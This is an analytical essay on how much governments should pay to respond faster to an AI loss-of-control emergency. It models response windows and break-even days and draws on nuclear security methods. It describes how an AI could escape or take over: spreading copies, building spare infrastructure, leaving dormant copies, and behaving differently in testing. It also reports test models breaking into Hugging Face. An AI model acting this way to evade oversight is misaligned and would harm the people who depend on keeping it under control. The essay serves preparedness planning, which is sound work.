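# How much a faster emergency response is worth when the speed of AI takeoff is uncertain

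## The question: paying now to respond sooner to an AI emergency

Preparedness for an AI emergency consists of the teams, equipment, contracts and legal powers that governments and AI companies pay for in advance so that they can act quickly if an AI system escapes human control. They pay for it every year, but it helps only in a year when something goes badly wrong, which may never happen.

Suppose a government can buy a package of such measures for $100 million a year, and that the package would cut the time it needs to stop an out-of-control AI system from 30 days after the first usable warning to 20. Over ten years the government would spend $1 billion, whether or not an emergency happened. These figures are illustrative.

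The value of responding ten days sooner depends on how long the threat stays stoppable, which nobody knows. If the AI system becomes unstoppable five days after the warning, the government fails with or without the package. If the system stays stoppable for six months, the government succeeds either way, and the package only shortens the disruption. The package turns failure into success only if the chance to stop the system closes after day 20 and before day 30. The package costs $10 million a year for each day saved, but that figure is a poor guide because the value of a saved day depends on how long the response would otherwise take. Cutting a response from 200 days to 190 also saves ten days, but it could easily be worth far more or far less than cutting one from 30 to 20.

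### What counts as the emergency

The emergency is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, uses the term for scenarios in which one or more such systems operate outside anyone's control, and people can regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. A chatbot that threatens a user doesn't meet this definition, because its developer can still switch it off.

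The review concentrates on active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines the people and tools that oversee it. It sets aside passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop making the important decisions themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses a similar definition, with "no clear path to regaining control" as its test, but covers both kinds. The difference matters here because passive loss of control would probably build up over years, so responding ten days sooner would do little against it.

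Ross Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University, bases his plan for such emergencies on the two halves of the definition. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that people need a response plan for cases where they can regain control at extreme cost, but that where they cannot regain it at all, such a plan is useless and the only work worth doing is prevention. He treats these as different kinds of scenario, but for valuing time it helps to think of them as stages as well. The same AI system might be stoppable at extreme cost this week and unstoppable next month, and a faster response is worth money because it may arrive before the system becomes unstoppable.

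Experts disagree about how likely an AI emergency is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some consider loss of control implausible, while others find outcomes as bad as human extinction credible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found the scenarios only weakly plausible, and gave this as a reason to keep monitoring the capabilities that could lead to them. The disagreement directly affects how much the government with $100 million to spend should pay for a faster response. If one adviser puts the chance of an emergency at 1% a year and another at 0.1%, both on little evidence, the first should be willing to pay about ten times as much for the same ten days, other things being equal.

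### Takeoff, window and decisive phase

Several lengths of time bear on the choice, and discussions of AI risk often run them together.

Takeoff is the transition from AI that can do the work of human AI researchers to AI far beyond human ability, and its speed is how long that transition takes. Speed matters here because AI progress may outpace official procedure. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI that can stand in for human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. A ministry might still take as long as it does now to hire staff, sign contracts or obtain legal powers.

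The usual vocabulary for takeoff speeds goes back to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes, hours or days. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one.

The survey *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects about a dozen definitions of takeoff. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, for example, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The survey also records the objection that the amount of work needed to make AI systems safe would be a better yardstick than Bostrom's clock time. That may be true for some purposes, but an emergency team takes days to act, and its response time has to be compared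 with the number of days available. Growth figures don't provide that number, since a takeoff that is slow by Christiano's definition could still leave only a week to stop an escaped AI system.

The window, written *W*, is the time from the first usable warning to the point after which no response can change the outcome. A warning is usable once it reaches people who could act on it, even if they still have to confirm it, so an alarming log entry that nobody has read does not count.

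Gruetzemacher describes one way a window might close. A capable AI system that has just gained its independence still depends on computers and networks that people can identify, so for a short time they can cut it off. Once it has set up spare infrastructure or spread copies of itself, they may no longer know what to disconnect. The window can also close before the first warning. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study, that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before people detect the risk. In that case the first warning is not usable, and a faster response would not help.

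Response time, *R*, starts at the same moment as the window and runs until the response takes effect. We can say a response has taken effect when it meets Gruetzemacher's account of containment, in which the AI system can no longer operate freely, although it may survive somewhere in a confined form. Removing it for good and repairing the damage can come later. Response time includes the time people spend confirming the warning and deciding what to do. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, so officials might spend a large part of their 30 days deciding whether they face an emergency.

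The government spends its $100 million on standby capacity, meaning people, equipment, contracts or legal powers that it keeps ready in case it needs them. Examples include an on-call technical team and a signed agreement under which a data-centre operator will disconnect certain machines on request. The days saved, *d*, are the resulting reduction in response time, which is ten days in the example.

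The decisive phase is the last part of a takeover, in which an AI system gains an advantage that people cannot reverse. It may be very short even when everything leading up to it is slow. An AI system might spend months gathering money, computers and access, and then need only an afternoon to disable the people who could still stop it.

An invented case puts all of these on one timeline. The takeoff lasts a year, and the decisive phase lasts six hours.

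| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | AI can do the work of human AI researchers, and the takeoff begins |
| 240 | The first usable warning arrives; the window opens and response time starts to run |
| 260 | A 20-day response takes effect |
| 264 | The decisive phase begins and ends within six hours; the window closes |
| 270 | A 30-day response takes effect, too late |
| 365 | AI is far beyond human ability, and the takeoff ends |

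The window here is a little over 24 days, which is different from the length of either the takeoff or the decisive phase. It depends as much on the people watching as on the AI system. If the warning had come on day 150, the AI system would have behaved exactly the same, but the window would have lasted 114 days and both responses would have succeeded. If nobody had noticed anything until the decisive phase began, both would have failed because the window would have lasted six hours at most.

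The window may close before the decisive phase, which would leave the government less time than the table shows. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date to plan around is the point of no return, when people lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly. This could come years before an AI system visibly rules anything. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, it is already too late even though no attack has happened and a superhuman AI system is still safely confined. Nobody knows how to give the system acceptable goals, other developers are about to build their own, and there is no time left to persuade them to stop.

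*AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario that Kokotajlo helped to write, shows how far apart these dates can be. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) recounts that the scenario's takeoff runs from the full automation of coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. In the darker of the scenario's two endings, the AI releases biological weapons in mid-2030, and most people die within hours of the trigger. (*My response to AI 2027* (2025) quotes this passage to dispute it, arguing that such an attack is much less certain to succeed than the scenario supposes.) By the time of the attack, the AI has already spent about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and it has whatever advantage it needed. Those hours are therefore not the window, or even the decisive phase, and an emergency team called out on the morning of the attack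 would be far too late.

Kokotajlo adds that influence over the future might be lost gradually over several years rather than on a single day. Giving the window a definite end is therefore a simplification, and it fits an AI system copying itself from server to server better than it fits a slow political defeat. It is still useful because it reduces the choice to comparing *R* with *W*. The response works if *R* is shorter than *W* and fails otherwise.

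### How saving time differs from prevention and delay

Money for a faster response competes with money for other safety work, and it is easy to credit one with the benefits of another.

Prevention lowers the chance of an emergency, for example by training AI systems not to resist correction or by restricting what they can access. A faster response improves the odds of surviving an emergency but usually doesn't change the chance of one. However, Gruetzemacher suggests that having credible containment ready might deter an AI system from attempting a takeover, because it would be less certain of the outcome. If so, the $100 million would also buy a little prevention. Because this depends on how a future AI system would reason, a government would be wise to check whether the package is worth its cost without the deterrent effect.

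Delay moves the emergency to a later date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, and call for developers to pause or substantially slow their work at the frontier. If a pause postponed the whole takeoff in the table by 60 days, the warning and the decisive phase would both come 60 days later and the window would still last 24 days, so a government that needs 30 days would still fail. The postponement would help only if people used the 60 days well, for example by building the standby capacity they lack.

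Slowing the takeoff, unlike postponing it, lengthens the time between the warning and the decisive phase. If the same events unfolded at half the speed, those 24 days would become 48, and the 30-day response would succeed without standby capacity. An earlier warning could also make the 30-day response succeed. If the warning in the table came on day 230 instead of day 240, that response would take effect on day 260, the same day as the 20-day response with the original warning. By this simple calculation, a day of earlier warning is worth the same as a day of faster response, and a government should buy whichever is cheaper. In practice, earlier warnings are probably less reliable, and acting on a false one does harm too.

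### What the government needs to know

The government's decision depends mainly on a measure's break-even days, the number of days it must save for its expected benefit to cover its cost. If the $100 million package breaks even at three days, the government should buy it and needn't settle whether it would save six days or ten. If it breaks even at forty, the package is a bad buy however well it works, because there are only thirty days to save.

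It also has to account for how the number changes between a takeoff that lasts weeks and one that lasts years. A quick takeoff probably brings short windows, but if most of them close within a week, a 20-day response is nearly as useless as a 30-day one. A takeoff of several years may leave windows so long that 30 days is ample. Cutting the response from 30 days to 20 would then be worth most at some takeoff speed in between, while a package that cut it from five days to one would be worth most at a different speed.

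Preparation can matter even if the decisive phase lasts only hours, provided the warning comes early enough. When the decisive phase in the table lasted six hours, the ten days still made the difference between success and failure, because the warning came more than three weeks earlier. Without such a warning, a 20-day procedure would be too slow, and Gruetzemacher allows that some kinds of loss of control could run faster than people can make decisions. Only measures that are already in place and can take effect without a meeting would then have any chance of working.

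## Where response time goes, and which parts preparation can shorten

Most of a 30-day response to an escaped AI system would probably pass before anyone disconnected a machine. People first have to notice that something is wrong (detection), check that it is real (verification), get permission to act (authorization), and bring together a team and its equipment (mobilization). Only then can they do the work (execution).

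Gruetzemacher sorts earlier writing on loss of control into a similar sequence of detection, verification, response and recovery, which is close to the one security teams use for hacking incidents. Splitting the response further into permission, assembly and action is useful because governments pay for different things to speed up each one.

Detection ends with the first usable warning, which is when response time starts. Response time, *R*, is therefore the sum of the other four steps:

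*R* = verification + authorization + mobilization + execution

Faster detection doesn't change *R*, but it lengthens the window.

The 30 days in the earlier example might divide up as follows, with and without the $100 million package. The figures are invented.

| Step | Without the package | With the package |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | 5 days | 4 days |
| Authorization | 16 days | 11 days |
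| Mobilization | 5 days | 1 day |
| Execution | 4 days | 4 days |
| Response time | 30 days | 20 days |

Because the steps add up, a measure can't save more days than the step it shortens takes. If the government spent all the money on a team that could start work as soon as it was called, the response would still take 25 days, and the window in the earlier example closed a little after 24. If legal powers agreed in advance cut authorization from 16 days to 6, the response would take 20 days even without a standby team.

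The sum assumes that each step waits for the one before it. In practice the government could call out the team as soon as it had confirmed the warning, while officials were still deciding what to do. Only the longer of those two steps would then count:

*R* = verification + max(authorization, mobilization) + execution = 5 + 16 + 4 = 25 days

This saves five days but causes some unnecessary call-outs. It also means a faster team would save no time, since even the slow team would be ready on day 10 and then wait until day 21 for permission. A faster team would help only if authorization took less than five days.

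### Detection

An AI system can misbehave for some time before anyone who could stop it finds out, sometimes because nobody is monitoring it. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) reports that, according to an employee, OpenAI closely monitors agents on its coding platform but does not by default monitor models undergoing evaluation, which run on a separate system.

Monitoring also has delays. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied methods from other safety-critical industries to a description of a generic AI developer, pieced together from public documents. They questioned whether a 30-minute lag in monitoring was short enough, given how quickly an AI system can act. If monitoring lags, even a sound order to stop may come too late.

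People who do notice something may not know whom to tell. In one scenario in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), worried employees at an AI company could have warned the US government but didn't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Wasil and colleagues proposed a hotline staffed by people trained to recognize an AI emergency, regular interviews with developers' employees, and resident auditors at the companies, modeled on nuclear inspectors. A year later, Somani and colleagues recommended similar measures, including protected channels for whistleblowers, and suggested that governments consider requiring companies to report incidents.

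Some governments now do. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compare the deadlines:

| Rule | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
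| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours for safety incidents |

A deadline limits how long a company can wait to report a warning sign, but it doesn't shorten the time the company takes to notice one. It also covers only the incidents specified in the law. Booth found that the California and New York laws require disclosure only if an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Early warnings usually involve much smaller incidents.

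Spending can improve detection only up to a point, because an AI system that behaves well until it is ready to act leaves nothing to detect before then. Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently during testing than in use, and add that people can run and modify openly published models where nobody monitors them.

### Verification

People need time to tell whether an alert means a fault, a human hacker or an AI system out of control. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, faced this problem in July 2026 after AI agents broke into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. AI did much of the reading, so the work took hours instead of the usual days.

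The company nearly lost some of that advantage because its staff first tried commercial AI models. The logs were full of real attack commands, so the models' safety filters blocked the requests. The staff switched to an openly published model on their own machines, and now advise other companies to vet such a model and have it ready before an incident. This is one of the few standby measures with even a rough estimate of the time it saves, but the estimate is the company's own and covers only the analysis part of the response.

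Responders can know what happened and still disagree about whether it is an emergency. Agreeing on thresholds in advance can shorten that argument, and China has made some progress on this. Its emergency law has four phases: preventing and preparing for disasters, watching for signs of one, responding when it comes, and rebuilding afterwards. Zhang and colleagues recount that a national standards committee applied the same phases to generative AI in guidelines that sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have separately proposed "yellow lines", at which a developer adds safeguards and oversight, and "red lines", which can trigger limits on further development or release.

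Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require every frontier developer to commit to thresholds of this kind. However, their thresholds mostly concern what a model can do in tests, and they compare their approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. An official might learn from a test result that a model can escape, but not whether a particular alert means that it has.

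A threshold for incidents is harder to write. According to Carlucci and colleagues, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, treats loss of control as a spectrum rather than a single event. Someone therefore has to choose the point where an emergency begins. If it is too low, officials will spend their time on false alarms. Gruetzemacher suggests that catastrophic cases may often be much easier to detect and verify than milder ones. That is plausible, but by the time a case is plainly catastrophic, much of the time available to respond may have passed.

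### Authorization

Even people who agree that they face an emergency may not know who is allowed to act. Carlucci and colleagues found that developers' published frameworks identify someone with authority to widen an AI system's use, but name no person or body with authority to pause or restrict it. They acknowledge that the companies may have settled this internally. Even so, an outside official with an urgent warning would have to find out whom to call.

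The permission a response needs depends on what has gone wrong. For accidental loss of control, such as a runaway interaction between many AI systems, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers that trip automatically, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, so that the decision is made in advance. Because an AI system that deliberately resists control adapts to what people do, Gruetzemacher recommends that officials authorize measures against it one at a time, starting with closer monitoring and isolating particular machines, then shutting down networks, and finally shutting down power and production. Each stage would need a legal framework like those governments use for national security.

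Officials will hesitate over the later stages for good reason, because cutting off power could kill people who depend on it. Gruetzemacher argues that officials are more likely to authorize a shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable, and recommends preparing supplies of food, medicine and electricity for one. If that is right, stockpiles and backup generators also shorten the response by reducing this hesitation.

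An episode in June 2026 shows how quickly a government can decide. According to Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, the AI company Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on June 9. Researchers at Amazon found a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the US Treasury Secretary on June 11. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary's letter imposing export controls arrived just after 5 p.m. Eastern Time. ABC News reported that night, in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), that the company had confirmed Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5 were both unavailable.

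The decision therefore took about a day after the warning reached the Treasury Secretary, and Anthropic carried it out within hours. Authorization evidently doesn't have to take weeks. But the officials had already been dealing with related issues. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, over a foreign organization's access to Mythos. The Treasury Secretary was already leading the government's response to that model, so the warning went straight to someone who had a view of the problem and access to the people who could act.

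The speed may also have meant less verification. Anthropic argued that the flaw was minor and that people could do the same with other available models. Officials considered Amazon's findings sufficient proof, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, which cites Politico's account of a "whirlwind 24 hours" of tense calls. Anthropic complained that the order didn't specify the national security concern. It said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law.

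Export controls were also poorly suited to the task. They barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Nolan explains that Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Moon (2026) reported in *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* that users would start to regain access on July 1, about 19 days after losing it. Those 19 days are an exercise cost, meaning the harm done by using a measure rather than by keeping it ready. A power written for this purpose might have worked just as fast with less disruption.

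### Mobilization and execution

Once officials have given permission, people still have to assemble. This can take longer if the right expert is asleep, nobody has signed a contract with the outside specialists, or the equipment is in use elsewhere. The break-in at Hugging Face ran over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Both Hugging Face and OpenAI brought in outside security firms during the incident. Signing a contract with such a firm beforehand can spare a company from negotiating one during an emergency.

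In 2024, Wasil and colleagues proposed a government AI emergency unit and regular drills. Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers run training exercises. A drill can reveal that the phone list is out of date while that is still easy to fix, but it doesn't save time by itself.

Execution is probably the hardest step to shorten by spending more on people. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. Responders may have to act against several of these in several countries, some of which may refuse to cooperate. Reserved equipment and agreements with data-centre operators help only at the sites they cover. If copies of the AI system are running on unidentified machines, even a larger team will still have to find those machines.

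Execution also takes longer than switching a system off, because responders must be able to keep it off. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained AI system might leave dormant copies and restart when people relax the containment. Response time ends at containment, but a government that plans only for the time up to that point may have to lift containment too early and start the response again.

### What the proposals give in times and costs

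Current proposals describe what to prepare in far more detail than how fast it must work or what it would cost. In the summary of their study, Somani and colleagues recommend rapid and flexible containment measures but give no number of hours or price. Gruetzemacher sorts measures into three classes of severity, also without times or prices, but judges that companies and governments could introduce circuit-breakers now with little political difficulty. Zhang and colleagues collect deadlines of hours and days, but these are for reporting an incident to a government, not for stopping it.

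Gruetzemacher calls Apollo Research's *Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) the most thorough and specific plan so far, and adopts its idea of sorting incidents by type, with a response for each. Sorting could save time during an incident because responders would not have to design a plan from scratch. A real incident, though, is a better source for estimating how long each step takes.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, timed

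The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking ability. Booth reports that observers called the break-in the first real case of an AI loss-of-control scenario. It does not meet the stricter definition used for emergencies, because OpenAI could still stop the tests. The case is useful here because OpenAI's later technical report gives the date, and sometimes the minute, of almost every step.

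| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | A second alert leads OpenAI to take an affected internal system offline |
| July 7 | Testing resumes |
| July 8 | The models reach the public internet |
| July 11–13 | The models break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who is behind it |
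| July 19, 12:03 UTC | A further alert reaches OpenAI |
| July 19, 17:37 UTC | OpenAI begins to stop the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its models were involved and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part in public |
| July 23–29 | OpenAI shuts down the remaining work that uses the models |

OpenAI's response time depends heavily on which alert it is measured from. After the July 19 alert, the company took five hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the tests. By July 23, about four days after the alert, it had reports that all work with the main family of models had stopped. It then found one more version, which it shut down on July 29, ten days after the alert. Nobody had counted that version, and a complete list of running models might have prevented the last six days of delay.

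The response time is very different when measured from the June 27 alert. That alert meets the definition of a usable warning because it reached on-call staff who investigated it and gave advice on whether to stop the test. OpenAI began stopping the tests 22 days later. An internal team had noticed disallowed internet access around May 26. Counting from then gives about 54 days, but it is unclear whether that team could have stopped anything.

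Counting the response time from June may be unfair. When the staff gave their advice, the break-in at Hugging Face was still two weeks away, and OpenAI did repair the weaknesses it found on July 5 and 6. One could treat July 19 as a separate emergency with its own warning. But OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

On either count, a faster team could have saved little time compared with the time lost in deciding whether there was an emergency. If OpenAI had kept a crew ready to stop the tests the moment the alert came in on July 19, it would have saved less than six hours. A rule in place in June requiring a halt for this kind of behaviour could have saved up to 22 days, but it would also have halted tests that turned out to be harmless.

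OpenAI's planned changes are largely of this second kind. The company is writing triggers that specify which behaviour staff must escalate and its severity, and it plans to decide who can pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Its outline of the plan sets no target times, so outsiders can't yet tell how many hours the changes should save.

Attribution, by contrast, was slow because the two companies did not compare their findings right away. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. They made the connection on July 20, nine days after the break-in began, when they compared findings and Hugging Face reported that the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in its investigation. OpenAI published its disclosure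 a day later (OpenAI, 2026). If the two security teams had already agreed to share such details, they might have made the connection during that first contact, three days sooner.

OpenAI in July and Anthropic in June were both dealing with models they could switch off themselves. Neither case shows how long execution would take against an AI system running on machines its developer does not control. It could take far longer than the four days in the invented example.

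## What one day saved is worth

A standby crew could have saved OpenAI about five hours on July 19, but that would probably have been worth little because the break-in at Hugging Face had ended six days earlier. If an AI system had been about to become unstoppable, the same five hours could have determined whether it was stopped. The value of saved time therefore depends on how likely it is that the last chance to act would pass during that time.

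### The formula

Suppose a preparedness measure would cut a response of *R* days by *d* days. As with the cut from 30 days to 20, it changes the outcome only if the window, *W*, closes during the days saved:

*R* − *d* < *W* ≤ *R*

The measure's expected benefit in a year is the chance of such a case multiplied by what the government gains from it:

Yearly benefit = *p* × *L* × *q* × *a* × P(*R* − *d* < *W* ≤ *R*)

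- *p* is the yearly chance of a loss-of-control emergency that gives a usable warning.
- *L* is the loss if the response fails, in dollars.
- *q* is the chance that a response works, given that it arrives in time.
- *a* is the availability of the standby capacity, meaning the chance that it works when people call on it. If it doesn't, the government is back to its old response time.
- The last term is the chance that the window closes during the days saved.

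Multiplying the terms treats them as independent, which probably overstates the value of very fast responses. An AI system capable enough to close the window within hours may also be harder to stop, so *q* could be lower when *W* is short. The formula also leaves out the expense and harm of responding, including the harm from responding to false alarms.

### Where the idea comes from

Nuclear security engineers have compared these two times since the 1970s. Once an alarm goes off, guards at a nuclear plant need to reach the intruder before the intruder reaches the target, so how fast they must be depends on how long the intruder will take.

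Sandia Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, turned this into a method called EASI, for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. Bennett presented it in *EASI* (1977) as simple enough to run on a programmable pocket calculator. The analyst lists the tasks an intruder must complete, the average time each one takes, the chance that a sensor detects it, and the guards' response time. EASI then gives the probability that the guards arrive before the intruder finishes the last task.

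*Users Guide for EASI Graphics* (Sasser, 1978) works through an invented act of sabotage. The intruder climbs a fence, crosses a yard, breaks through an outer door, walks down a hallway and breaks through an inner door to reach a vital component. A camera in the yard has a 30% chance of detecting the intruder, and a sensor on the outer door has a 97% chance. Sasser gives the results for response times of four and three minutes, and the other rows follow from the same formula.

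| Guards' response time | Chance of interrupting the intruder |
|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 0.27 |
| 5 minutes | 0.27 |
| 4 minutes | 0.35 |
| 3 minutes | 0.88 |
| 2 minutes | 0.91 |

One minute is worth far more in the middle of the table than at either end. An intruder who sets off the alarm at the outer door needs another 3.6 minutes, on average, to finish, so cutting the guards' response from four minutes to three usually means they arrive in time instead of just too late. Guards who take five or six minutes can succeed only if the camera has already caught the intruder in the yard, so cutting their response from six minutes to five gains almost nothing.

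A later training exercise, Sandia National Laboratories' *Path Analysis* (2011), has a similar result. Cutting the guards' response time from 146 seconds to 90 raises the chance that they interrupt the intruder from 0.54 to 0.88. The faster guards can still act on an alarm from the reactor building's vehicle doors, while the last alarm that leaves the slower guards enough time comes earlier, as the intruder runs to the building. Adding barriers at the target that delay the intruder by two minutes raises the chance to 0.99, after which another sensor on the fence makes no visible difference.

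The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems* (2021) uses the same reasoning. It counts a chance to detect an intruder as "timely" only if the response would take less time than the intruder still needs. It rates a security system by multiplying the probability that guards interrupt the intruder by the probability that they then win the fight. In the AI formula, the first probability corresponds to the chance that *R* is shorter than *W*, and the second to *q*. The handbook also notes that a barrier helps the response only if it slows the intruder after detection. Similarly, measures that slow an escaping AI system help the response only if they slow it after the first usable warning, which is when the window opens.

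Computer security arrived at a similar rule in the 1990s. The security writer Winn Schwartau called it time-based security, and set it out in *Time-based security explained* (1998). In a column for Times Higher Education, Schwartau recalled working it out on bar napkins in Warsaw. A network is secure if its protection holds for longer than its owners take to detect an attack and react to it:

protection time > detection time + reaction time

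If we subtract detection time from both sides, the left side becomes the window *W*, the time that remains once the owners know about the attack, and the rule becomes *W* > *R*. Schwartau gives the example of a jewellery store where the alarm and police response take a total of 121 seconds. If the store's glass gives no protection, robbers have 121 seconds before the police arrive, but glass that held for longer than that would let the police get there first.

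*When to Invest in Security* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) illustrates the rule with a real failure. In February 2014, the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight hijacked the plane and told ground control that it was heading for Geneva, so detection was immediate. The plane landed at 6:02 on a Monday morning. The Swiss Air Force sent no escort because it did not start work until 8:00.

The AI case is harder than these in two ways. First, a plant can measure how long its doors hold by having people break through them, but nobody has measured how quickly an AI system would close the window for responding. Second, EASI estimates the chance of stopping a particular attack but doesn't account for how likely that attack is. Sasser notes that analysts can't use it to choose which attacks to examine, either. A government deciding whether to pay for a faster response also needs some estimate of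 *p*.

### The example in numbers

All the inputs here are illustrative. Suppose the chance of an emergency is 0.1% a year, or one in a thousand, and the loss if the response fails is $10 trillion. That is less than a tenth of the world's yearly output, and counting it simply as dollars ignores the possibility that one ruinous loss is worse than many small ones adding up to the same sum. Let *q* × *a* be 0.4, which would be the case if a timely response worked half the time and the standby capacity were available 80% of the time. Then:

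*p* × *L* × *q* × *a* = 0.001 × $10 trillion × 0.4 = $4 billion a year

A faster response would be worth this much if every window closed during the days it saved. Most windows don't, so the government also needs a probability distribution for *W*.

Suppose the window could last anything from one hour to three years, with the same probability for every doubling. A window of one to two days is then as likely as one of 10 to 20 days or 100 to 200 days. Statisticians call this a log-uniform distribution, and it is a common choice when people don't know even the rough scale of a quantity. Three years is 26,280 hours, so the chance that the window closes during the days saved is:

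P(*R* − *d* < *W* ≤ *R*) = ln(*R* / (*R* − *d*)) / ln(26,280)

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln(26,280) is about 10.18. For a cut from 30 days to 20, this gives 0.405 / 10.18, or about 4%. Out of a hundred emergencies, roughly 61 would have windows too short even for the 20-day response, and 35 would have windows long enough for the 30-day response. The package would make a difference in the other four. Multiplying 4% by $4 billion gives about $159 million a year, so the package is worth its $100 million.

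To find the break-even days, we can ask how likely the window must be to close during the days saved for the benefit to equal the cost. The answer is $100 million divided by $4 billion, or 2.5%. Solving for *d* gives:

*d* = 30 × (1 − e^(−0.025 × 10.18)) ≈ 6.7 days

The package should save ten days, so it could fall about three days short and still pay for itself. The margin depends heavily on *p*.

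| Yearly chance of an emergency | Break-even days | Value of cutting 30 days to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.75 | $1.6 billion a year |
| 0.1% | 6.7 | $159 million a year |
| 0.01% | 27.6 | $16 million a year |

At 1%, the package would pay for itself by saving 18 hours. At 0.01%, it would have to cut the response from 30 days to 2.4. Execution alone took four days in the earlier breakdown, and the package did nothing to shorten it, so faster verification, authorization and mobilization could not save enough time to justify the cost.

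### Why a day is worth more when the response is already short

With the log-uniform distribution, cutting a response from three days to two is worth the same $159 million as cutting one from 30 days to 20. Both remove a third of the response time, and the formula depends only on the ratio of the old time to the new one. The period from day 20 to day 30 is ten times as long as the period from day 2 to day 3, but the window is a tenth as likely to close on any given day in it.

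The value of a single day therefore rises steeply as the response gets shorter.

| One day saved | Value per year |
|---|---|
| From 300 days to 299 | $1.3 million |
| From 30 days to 29 | $13 million |
| From 10 days to 9 | $41 million |
| From 3 days to 2 | $159 million |
| From 2 days to 1 | $272 million |

Saving one day would justify spending $100 million a year only if the response already took less than about four and a half days. Governments shouldn't necessarily spend all their money on responses that are already fast, though, because cutting a day from a three-day response is probably much harder than cutting one from a month-long response. It may be impossible if people need those three days to find and disconnect machines.

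Because each further day saved is worth more than the last, officials can also go wrong by judging measures one at a time. Suppose three measures each cost $80 million a year and save five days. Any one alone would cut the response from 30 days to 25, which is worth about $72 million, so officials judging each separately would reject all three. Together they would cut it to 15 days, which is worth about $272 million and costs $240 million, so the government should buy all three.

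### How much depends on the log-uniform assumption

There is no evidence that windows really follow a log-uniform distribution. The table compares it with other assumptions, keeping every other input the same.

| Assumption about the window | Cutting 30 days to 20 | Cutting 3 days to 2 | Break-even days, starting from 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform, 1 hour to 3 years | $159 million | $159 million | 6.7 |
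| Log-uniform, 1 minute to 30 years | $98 million | $98 million | 10.2 |
| Log-uniform, 1 day to 1 year | $275 million | $275 million | 4.1 |
| Every length from 1 hour to 3 years equally likely | $37 million | $4 million | 27.4 |
| Clustered around 25 days | $642 million | $45 million | 1.8 |

In the clustered case, window lengths follow a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and about two-thirds of windows last between 9 and 68 days.

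The package's value depends on the end points of the range. Widening the range to between one minute and 30 years spreads the same probability over more doublings, so each doubling gets less. The package is then worth slightly less than it costs, even though there is no new evidence about windows of 20 to 30 days.

Changing the shape of the distribution matters more. If every length up to three years is equally likely, nearly all windows are longer than a month, and speeding up a 30-day response rarely helps. A cut from 30 days to 20 is also no longer worth the same as a cut from three days to two, because that equality comes entirely from the log-uniform assumption. The package could be worth even less under a distribution with two peaks. If half of all windows closed within a day and the rest lasted more than 100 days, cutting the response from 30 days to 20 would be worth nothing.

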